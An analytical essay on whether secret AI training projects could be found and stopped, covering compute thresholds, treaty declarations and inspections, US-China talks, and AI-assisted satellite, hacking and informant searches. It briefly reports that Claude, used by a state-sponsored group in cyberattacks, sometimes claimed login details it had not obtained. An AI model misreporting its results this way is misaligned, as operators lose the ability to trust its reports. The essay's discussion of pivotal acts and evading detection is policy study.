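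Some dangerous capabilities may not start with the big spenders. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its training took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Such tools could help someone design a biological weapon. They are a long way from superintelligence, but a searcher who wants to stop every catastrophic AI would have to decide whether to include them.

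### Would secrecy or a halt slow the gain?

Companies already keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that advances at the leading companies now spread through leaks, others having the same idea, and above all employees who change jobs.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that this could slow small developers a great deal, but finds that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely. If the leader's methods improve tenfold a year and only a threefold gain reaches outsiders, a follower with a hundredth of the compute needs 4.2 years to reach the leader's present level, instead of the two it would need if the full gain were shared. That would give the searcher much more time, but only as long as thousands of employees at several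 companies kept the methods secret. An employee may be able to explain the idea behind a training method in a conversation, whereas stealing a model requires copying a very large file.

Secrecy also makes the search harder. A searcher has to base the minimum size of a dangerous project on the best methods any project has. If a rival has kept a tenfold improvement secret, the searcher will be looking for a site ten times too large. Published research at least lets the searcher know how fast the target is shrinking.

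Halting research would gain the searcher more time than any other measure in this area. If a halt held software gains to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes for a treaty, it would be about 7.5 years before a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could fit into a 10-megawatt site, and nearly 23 years before it could fit into sixteen H100s.

Whether governments could enforce a halt is much less clear. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially, because most of the gain they can explain depended on increasing scale. Barnett's analysis suggests that limits on compute alone would not slow it dramatically. They may both be partly right. A cap on compute would keep researchers from finding and using the methods that need the largest training runs, but a small group could still make ordinary improvements with eight chips. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding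 such a group from outside. A halt would also leave everything already published in circulation.

Algorithms could also start improving much faster. Scher and Thiergart point out that improving them is mostly intellectual work, which AI systems may take over relatively early. The Epoch AI essay gives something like a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then need only 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in 18 days. The project that achieved this would have strong reasons to keep its methods secret, so its rivals would not get them at once. But a single leak would make nearly every list of suspicious sites out of date.

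### Published and stolen models

The formula describes groups that train a model from scratch, which a group with an open-weight or stolen model doesn't need to do. Pilz and colleagues contrast publishing a model with offering access over the internet, where the developer can charge users, watch for abuse and cut people off. After publication, the developer loses this control and can't take the model back.

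Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If that lag held for a dangerous capability, anyone could download a model with it about four months after the leading developer reached it. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, it would take about nine months before a 10-megawatt site could match a training run that had needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Publication would therefore spread the capability sooner than better algorithms would, and to people who could never have afforded to train the model.

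The lag is an average over ordinary capabilities, and it depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. They might stop if a model were obviously dangerous, and governments could forbid them to publish it. Open-weight developers are easy to find because they want people to use their work. But a developer may not notice what its model can do before releasing it, and a model that is safe on release can become more capable afterwards.

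Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model by as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute would, and that the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times the compute on tests of science and mathematics. A tenfold gain would make Llama 3.1-405B equivalent to a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gains from different techniques do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to training, they measured an eightfold gain, where the separate results had predicted almost 22-fold. Recent open-weight models already include reasoning training, so a group that downloads one would need a newer technique to gain as much again.

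A rival that stole a leading developer's weights would have no lag, because it would get the leader's model that day without having to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief would still need chips to run and improve the model, but not many. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, have enough fast memory to hold and run it.

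Copies are much harder to find than the hardware that runs them. The same 810 gigabytes fit on a drive that costs about as much as a pair of shoes and uses no electricity while it sits in a drawer. Nobody can count the copies of a published model, and if a model is stolen, its owner may not know that a copy exists. A search for data centres could find every site running the model on a given day and still miss someone who planned to load it a year later.

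## What declarations and inspections add to outside observation

A company or government acting alone has to rely on sources that don't require the other country's permission, such as satellite photographs of data centres and reports from informants. A government that has an agreement with its rival can also ask for a list of the rival's AI sites and send inspectors to check it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by whose consent they need. Five are national technical means, which a state can use by itself: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access to the other country to inspect its data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer, inspectors would interview staff, audit training records and perhaps review code. The remaining two require special hardware: chips that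 report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

For the two hardware methods, the chip maker's consent matters most. The United States could require such features in the chips Nvidia exports without asking China, but it can't require them in Huawei's.

An agreement can also improve methods that work without one. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites, and a similar promise would help anyone searching for data centres from above. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they probably couldn't tell what the chips were doing last month unless the chips kept a log.

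### How a list changes the search

Suppose a searcher finds a 30-megawatt building full of computers. Without a declaration, the searcher has to work out who runs it and what they are doing, and neither is visible from outside. If the agreement requires the country to declare all such buildings, the searcher can first check the address against the list. If the building isn't listed, the country has broken the agreement, whatever the computers are being used for.

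Declarations can narrow the search for forbidden work. Suppose a country has 500 large data centres, two of which do forbidden work. A site picked at random has a 0.4% chance of being one of the two. If the country declares 495 sites, deliberately leaving out the two and forgetting three harmless ones, an undeclared site has a 40% chance of doing forbidden work, a hundred times as high. This assumes that inspectors can rule out forbidden work at the declared sites. If they can't, the country could run the project at one of those sites.

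Under the MIRI draft treaty, members would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a project was for.

Inspectors can also check a declaration against physical evidence and other people's records. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's inspectors analysed samples from the plant and concluded that there had been several operations. American satellite images pointed to two places that might hold waste from the undeclared operations. North Korea refused to let inspectors into either, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors found within a year that the declaration was false, but they couldn't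 establish how much plutonium the country had.

Inspectors could compare a country's declared list of AI chips with the makers' sales records and question the last known buyer of any chip that isn't on the list.

### Six layers, and what is left after a refusal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared computing was what its operator claimed, meaning that the model came from the stated code and data and has the properties the agreement requires. The second is to establish that nobody is doing undeclared computing, whether in an unreported part of a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on many scattered chips. An actor who wants to stop every project mostly needs the second.

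They propose six layers of verification and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. National intelligence is the only layer they say a state might manage unilaterally. The other entries in the last column are inferences from what each layer physically requires.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What is left if the state refuses entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Little, since the owner must release the logs |
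| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strongest versions need new hardware | Nothing |
| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate total computing, and trusted chips check the declared part | Unsolved technical problems | Nothing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a safe way to report violations and a reason to use it | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Some, through rewards and contacts abroad |
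| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie | Only people who have left the country |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for third parties to check | Most of it |

A refusal would remove the layers that might eventually give the most exact answers. For now, the loss would be smaller than the table suggests, because those layers hardly exist. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research on them has advanced a good deal. They consider the three layers that rely on people closer to ready, and two of those would still partly work after a refusal. Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers no assurance about smaller ones.

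Other states can treat a refusal to allow inspections as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. This only works against a state that has signed, because one that never agreed to inspections has plenty of ordinary reasons to keep foreign officials out of its data centres. Even a refusal that suggests guilt doesn't reveal the location of a second site that the searcher hasn't heard of.

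### The terms of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, with a technical body to do the daily work. Within 120 days, each member would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would also submit a register listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days.

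Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval to move them. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so a country couldn't explain a shortage by claiming it had thrown chips away. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

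Verification at the declared sites would be continuous. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs would need approval from physically present inspectors representing both countries. If nobody could verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which members would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would suit a new inspectorate with few staff, but they acknowledge that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

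The draft also provides for *challenge inspections*, visits that one member can demand when it suspects another of a violation. These would let a searcher follow up leads from satellites and informants. If those leads point to 50 suspicious buildings and one is a real secret project, inspectors can go inside and check, while an actor without access has to keep watching all 50, ignore some, or attack places that are probably harmless.

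Inspectors can look only as often as the agreement allows. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. If a secret test had taken place at one of 50 equally suspicious sites, seven inspections would have a 14% chance of including that site, and three would have a 6% chance. The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

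Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and makes its proactive decisions by consensus. Unless the draft's detailed inspection terms override those rules, China and the United States could each veto inspections of sites on their own territory. A veto would look bad, but it would still prevent the inspection. States may also be reluctant to request inspections. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

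### Would China cheat?

The treaty's drafters often hear that China would sign and then start a secret project. They answer that a country that cheated would have to evade many methods at once, including supplier audits, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. They still expect some chips to go undetected. One of them guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, a number that would shrink as the hidden chips wore out.

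Inspectors would also monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban. Inspectors could interview these people or work inside the companies that employ them. An outside observer might notice that a well-known researcher had stopped publishing, but an inspector could ask her what she was working on.

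The drafters expect that leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone will demand increasingly intrusive checks until they are satisfied, and will threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refuses.

The guess about hidden chips is less reassuring than it sounds, because 10,000 H100s at 40% use could perform the treaty's maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 500,000 could do it in under an hour and a half. The treaty would therefore stop a cheat from building something dangerous only if the dangerous level is far above 10²⁴ FLOP, or if the hidden chips wear out before the project reaches that level. The ban on research also has to hold, since otherwise better algorithms would lower that level.

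The argument about force assumes that leaders share the drafters' fear. If they do, they have less reason to cheat, but a frightened government might also start a secret project because it expects its rival to have one. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

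The access a state needs to confirm that its rival is complying may also reveal information it could use against that rival in a later war. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare.

How hard it is to verify compliance without exposing other secrets depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a state can check them by satellite and learn little else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley puts AI between the two. A training cluster is an industrial site that is easy to spot, but the same machines may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

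To check that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. They could also use this information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research.

Governments have good reason to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In 1999 American officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

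Daley proposes requiring monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, a property called *filterability*. The inspected state could check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. For example, chips might prove cryptographically that a training run stayed under the limit, without disclosing the training method. Daley says it is conjecture whether this could work against a determined state.

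An AI system that is good at detecting forbidden training is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same data, so better technology doesn't simply solve the problem. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system might learn from data its rival has stored. Collecting less data would protect the inspected state's secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more intrusive checks.

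### Would a state declare sites that it expects to lose?

The MIRI register would serve very well as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say that consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. They count this as an advantage because a credible threat to disable the chips would deter a member from breaking out of the agreement.

A state deciding whether to declare a site has to compare two risks. Let *a* be the chance that a rival disables a declared site, *q* the chance that searchers find a hidden one, *L* the loss of the site, and *S* the further punishment for hiding it. If a hidden site that searchers find is always disabled, and the state has no other reason for secrecy, it does better to declare when

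*a* × *L* < *q* × (*L* + *S*).

With *q* at 0.2 and *S* at half of *L*, the state should declare its sites if it thinks the chance of losing a declared site is below 30%. If it is certain to lose every declared site, it should hide them unless the punishment for hiding is more than four times as bad as the loss. The MIRI draft makes declaring more attractive by allowing only members to own large clusters or buy AI chips freely, but that is worth little to a state that expects to lose the chips anyway.

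States have given rivals the locations of valuable targets before. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty. This was fairly safe because each side's submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. A country that declared its data centres and then lost them might retaliate in some other way, but it would have no hidden reserve of computing power unless it had cheated.

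In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, which left the outside world knowing less about Iran's uranium than before. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks, and the agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The bombing wasn't the only cause, because Iran had been restricting inspectors for years.

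A threat encourages a state to declare its sites only if declaring them makes the state safer. The threats in the MIRI draft apply to those who break the rules or refuse to join. But a pivotal act would stop every rival project, even in countries that had reported everything truthfully, so a government that expected one would have no reason to be truthful. It would probably declare the sites satellites had already found and leave some chips undeclared as insurance.

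Even if the actor prepares in secret, its rivals have reason to withhold their registers if they think it might soon be able to disable their data centres and would want to. They have grounds to suspect this, because proponents of pivotal acts have discussed the idea in public for years. A private company can't sign a treaty, but a government could sign one to collect its rivals' registers. This might work once, and the government would then have to hope that the registers were complete.

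The actor may not want an agreement either. Daley argues that a country that expects a lead in AI to be decisive has little incentive to join even a modest scheme for mutual warning, because the scheme would weaken its advantage. An actor planning a pivotal act has the same reason to stay out.

Sealed declarations, which arms-control researchers have proposed for nuclear weapons, might let states declare their AI clusters without revealing all their locations. A state would hand over an encrypted entry for each cluster and could not alter it later. If another state found a cluster, the owner would have to unlock the matching entry to prove that it had already declared the site. The searching state could still recognise an undeclared site, but would not receive a map of the declared ones. The method protects a site only until someone finds it or inspectors visit.

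### Where talks between the United States and China stand

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention declaring chips, limiting training or admitting inspectors.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims in November, before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released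 after the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Rivalry over chips continued throughout, and the Commerce Department issued its latest restrictions three days before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

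Even the incident channel needs much preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A searcher would learn about a foreign project through the channel only after something had gone wrong, and only if the other government chose to report it. The domestic reporting rules might be more useful in the long run, because a government can't declare projects it doesn't know about.

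Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. For now, anyone in either country searching for the other's AI projects has to work almost entirely without its consent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have a tariff deal to finish.

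## How much a more capable AI would help the search

People who favour a pivotal act often reply that an AI strong enough to stop every rival could also find them, with or without anyone's consent. They are partly right. A capable AI could read and compare the enormous amounts of material involved much faster than analysts can. But parts of the search are slow because nobody has the information, and better reasoning doesn't supply it.

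Bayes' rule shows the difference:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence at a secret project ÷ chance of it elsewhere).

Suppose one in 1,000 similar buildings contains a secret project. If a certain electricity record is 50 times as likely at a secret project as elsewhere, finding it raises the chance that a building contains one to about 5%. A better analyst may spot that record among millions, or estimate the ratio more accurately. But if a photograph would look the same whether or not the building contained a project, the chance stays at one in 1,000 however clever the analyst is.

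Statisticians can sometimes calculate how much a better analyst could improve on an existing method. Kimpson and colleagues compared their method for detecting training from a data centre's power use with the best possible test on the same simulated data, at the same rate of false alarms. Their detection rate was within 0.04 of the optimum, so a superintelligence using the same data could catch at most four more training runs in every hundred. The searcher still needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second.

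### Reading images and joining records

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government, already relies heavily on AI. Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that its systems made millions of detections a day. Its targeting system, Maven, had 20,000 active users, over four times as many as in March 2024. With Maven's help, 20 people at Fort Bragg matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says* reports that an NGA official told a 2026 conference on geospatial intelligence that 85 to 90% of the contracts awarded so far under Luno, the agency's programme for buying commercial analysis, used some form of AI.

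These are officials' claims about their own programmes, and military targets are often easier to recognise than a data centre. Still, they suggest that AI could remove one obstacle to searching a whole country by satellite, the need for people to examine all the images. Epoch AI's analysts looked over a single Mississippi county by eye. A better model could do the same for every county in the world, if sharp enough images exist.

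It would then have to distinguish between buildings that look alike. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about one megawatt. Going by the published counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are at least that large. Big hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also draw similar amounts of power continuously.

Combining sources helps the search, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have a strange electricity record. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites to check, and that 1% of innocent sites look suspicious in images and, independently, 1% have suspicious electricity records. Each test alone would flag about 100 innocent sites, but only about one would be flagged by both. A real project would stand out this clearly only if it looked suspicious in both. Purchase, property and hiring records could narrow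 the list further, and an AI could check them for every site, while a human investigator has time for only a few.

The NGA has a similar system for ports, which reads commercial images, shipping notices, periodicals and port websites to track each port's facilities. Whitworth says it cut data preparation time by 90%. The agency has also awarded the satellite company Planet a new $22 million contract option for AI that spots ships operating secretly (Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*).

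An AI can't combine records that it can't obtain or that nobody made. If a dealer sells 200 chips for cash and writes nothing down, the AI has no record of the sale to find, though it may be able to make a good guess from other evidence. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world, from social secrets, which are facts about people. Mathematicians could discover public-key cryptography by thinking, even though British intelligence kept it secret for years, but nobody can work out the address of a hidden data centre by thinking alone.

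A data centre's address is closer to a social secret, because officials chose it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, an AI might predict what leaders said in a private meeting without any leak. A searcher could use a prediction of where officials would put a data centre to choose which district to photograph next, but the prediction would be a poor reason to attack a building.

### Entering networks

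A searcher who hacked into a data centre's network could learn who uses the chips and what they are running, the main information that outside observation lacks. A more capable AI could therefore help the search most by hacking, because it could obtain new data as well as interpret existing data.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. Pruet and colleagues write that AI is improving rapidly at cyber security and may become extraordinary at it before it is equally good at other things. A searcher might therefore have superhuman help with hacking well before it had a superintelligence.

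A government that expects to face an opponent with a more capable AI has good reason to disconnect its project from outside networks, and training in one building doesn't require the internet. *Espionage in Our AI Future* says that only human sources may be able to obtain some information, such as information on isolated computers. A project spread over many sites has to keep them connected, so better hacking should help more against dispersed projects.

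Physical access to a data centre is sometimes an alternative to searching remotely. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that data centres where several companies rent space hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The landlords rarely reveal who their tenants are. Shah and Feldman warn that a neighbour or a maintenance worker could spy on an American AI company there more easily than a hacker could. They describe a vulnerability, not a known theft. A searcher could use the same access to learn which companies are inside. Someone would still have to get a job or rent space in the building, and a better AI would speed that up only a little.

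### Recruiting and questioning people

AI can help intelligence officers prepare for a conversation with a source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* says the leading models already rival people at persuasion in limited settings, and proposes using them to advise officers on how to approach a particular source. It also notes that some people who work on AI fear it could end humanity, and may respond better to an appeal about safety than to one about national rivalry. Someone inside a secret superintelligence project could well be one of them.

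Checking whether a source is telling the truth is harder. The article cites an AI that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and predicts lower accuracy in the field. Even a 98% accurate test would accept many liars if most volunteers are lying. If 1,000 people offer information and ten of them are truthful, the test accepts nearly all ten but also about 20 liars, so about two-thirds of the people it accepts are lying.

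A would-be informant with no access to secrets can also use AI to make up a plausible career history, office gossip and documents, and then to make up more when the officer asks follow-up questions. This makes the test above more important and probably less accurate.

The best-placed people may also be out of reach. A searcher can't persuade someone it hasn't identified, or meet someone whose government doesn't let them travel. If no current employee will talk, the searcher may have to wait until a willing person is hired and given access, which can take years however capable the searcher's AI is.

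### Sensors, visits and time

Whitworth said all his agency's data and analysis are meaningless unless it collects the right images at the right time. In military exercises, new software has cut the time needed to request a satellite image from 60 minutes to five, but the satellite still has to pass over the place and have a clear view of it.

Coverage improves when governments add sensors. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, says it launched more than 200 small ones in two years, according to Defense Daily. But satellites can't see everywhere. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that satellites would probably be good at tracking the construction of a data centre on the sea floor, but that finding a completed one would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart say that several geophysical methods can already detect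 underground construction. In both cases the best evidence appears during construction, and a better AI can't recover it five years later if nobody collected it at the time.

Visits also take time. Suppose images and records leave 2,000 suspicious buildings, and the searcher has 20 teams abroad that can each check one building a week. Checking them all would take 100 weeks. If a better AI can cut the list to 200 without discarding a real project, it would take ten. Shortening the list may be the most useful thing better reasoning does for physical collection, but it depends on the AI having enough data to rule out 1,800 buildings safely.

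AI might also invent new kinds of sensor. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one first went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of where planners now expect it to be when that submarine retires.

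The paper says that AI shows promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make magnetic sensors for detecting submarines more practical, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A similar advance in sensors for heat, vibration or electrical activity is hypothetical, but it might make buildings that look identical today easy to tell apart. The searcher would still have to manufacture the sensors and get them close enough to the buildings. Yudkowsky's imagined nanomachines avoid this delay only because they can spread everywhere by themselves.

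### What rivals can do with AI

Better AI would also help the projects being searched for. Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which summarizes a RAND report he helped write, lists "hiding versus finding" among four military contests that AI could affect. It describes research on how AI will change warfare as still at an early stage.

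One danger is a flood of false information. *Espionage in Our AI Future* imagines a country that produces ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper who couldn't tell them apart would have only a one in eleven chance of picking a real call. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks argued that armed forces might go further and arrange decoys and false signals so that neither people nor machines could make sense of the result.

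The evidence that this kind of deception works in practice is weaker than the theoretical case for it. RAND found in 2022 that attempts to make objects invisible to image-recognition systems posed less risk to the American military than academic research implied, because they are hard to carry out in the real world. Combining different sensors reduces the risk further. Concealment can also require much more compute. In small-scale experiments, the one strategy that defeated the power-meter test of Kimpson and colleagues over short periods needed 93 to 267% more compute for the same result.

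The side that plans further ahead has an advantage in deception. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks attractive until one considers its consequences several steps later. An AI that can plan past that point can trap one that can't. A searcher with a much better AI would be hard to fool this way, but a slightly better AI would give less protection, particularly since the rivals know where their own chips are.

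### A model of hiding against detection

Stephen Herzog, who is affiliated with Harvard's Belfer Center, and David Allison of Yale have modelled a similar contest over secret nuclear weapons programmes. In Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, *P* measures the technology that helps a country build weapons secretly and *D* the technology that helps others detect it. The chance of detecting an attempt is

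0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.4 × (*P* − *D*))).

The chance is 98% when detection leads by ten points and 12% when it trails by ten, so small changes matter a great deal when the two are close. *P* starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. *D* starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. Countries start secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year.

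The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. The third column assumes two modest improvements in detection, after three and seven years. The last column assumes three large improvements, after one, three and six years.

| Scenario | Hiding technology doubles every | With modest improvements | With large, early improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 |
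| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The highest possible figure is 0.45, because searchers in the model always have at least a 10% chance of detection. In the model's fastest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months. The first large improvement delays this by only about four months, and the others come too late. If easier hiding also tempts more countries to try, the same scenario gives 1.44 undetected attempts with modest improvements and 0.90 with large ones.

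Allison and Herzog describe their model as a way to structure the problem, not a prediction, and they chose many of its numbers because those values seemed plausible. At least one of their checks also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. Their conclusion about timing is more useful than the figures. When hiding improves quickly, improving detection two years sooner reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement.

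An actor with the world's best AI would be better placed than the inspectors in this model, because it could keep improving its analysis without waiting for a crisis, while its rivals would have only older AI to help them hide. But a lead would not solve the problem permanently. In the model's fastest scenario, with modest improvements, keeping hiding technology a year behind delays by a year the point at which it overtakes detection.

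### What depends on the size of the lead

A searcher needs AI good enough to read the world's satellite images and records, but doesn't need to be far ahead of its rivals, because concrete and cooling fans don't become harder to see when a rival's AI improves. If several governments have equally good AI, they can all carry out this part of the search.

Hacking, exposing false informants and seeing through deception depend on having a lead over the rival's AI, because the rival can use that AI to defend its networks and plan its deceptions. An AI that could enter almost any connected network today may succeed much less often against defenders whose models are only a few months behind. Even a large lead is of little use until an agency has learned to use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly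 on how well they assimilate it.

A larger lead can't make up for having no access to an isolated network or no images of a construction site. Launching satellites, visiting buildings and recruiting sources also take time, during which rivals catch up. If the visits take 100 weeks and the lead is one year, rivals will have reached the searcher's original level before the last team reports. An actor that expects a short lead would therefore have to gather most of its images and recruit most of its sources before it has the more capable AI.

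## Judging whether the list is complete

Nobody can prove that no secret project exists. Daley (2026) concedes this in *Proving the Negative*, even for a treaty with inspections. A leader with a list of rival projects can still use a few standard calculations to estimate how many are missing. The detection rates in these calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### How good the search has to be

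The more projects there are, the more reliable a search has to be to find them all. The table extends the earlier example of twenty projects to smaller and larger numbers.

| Number of projects | Chance of finding all, at 95% each | Chance needed for each, to be 95% sure of all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that missing one project doesn't change the chance of missing another. If the only possible mistake were one that hid every project at once, such as looking for the wrong kind of chip, the chance of finding all twenty would be 95%, but a failed search would miss all twenty.

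An agency would struggle to show that its search is 99.7% reliable. It could test its analysts by asking them to find sites whose locations it already knows. If they found 20 out of 20, the agency could be 95% confident only that their success rate was above 86%. To show 99.7% reliability, they would have to find about 1,000 test sites without a miss, which may be more than all the world's data centres above 10 megawatts. The test sites would also have to be as well hidden as a real secret project.

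Nuclear inspectors have a good record, but it has the same weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest monitoring system for each of three kinds of treaty had no known major failure and had caught every known attempt at a serious violation, though there were at most a few such attempts. Catching three out of three would show, with 95% confidence, only that a system catches more than 37% of attempts, and a violation that nobody noticed would not be in the record. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

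### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A searcher can do the same with two lists of sites from different sources:

estimated total = sites on first list × sites on second list ÷ sites on both.

Suppose satellite images show 40 sites, purchasing records show 30, and 24 sites are on both lists. The first list includes 24 of the 30 sites on the second, or 80%, so it probably includes about 80% of all sites. That gives an estimated total of 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two lists contain 46 different sites, which leaves about four unfound. With samples this small, the true total could by chance be as high as about 55, so the searcher may be missing anywhere from none to about nine.

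The estimate is too low if sites missing from one source also tend to be missing from the other. If there were ten more secret sites that appeared in neither source, both lists would stay the same and the formula would still give 50, but the true total would be 60.

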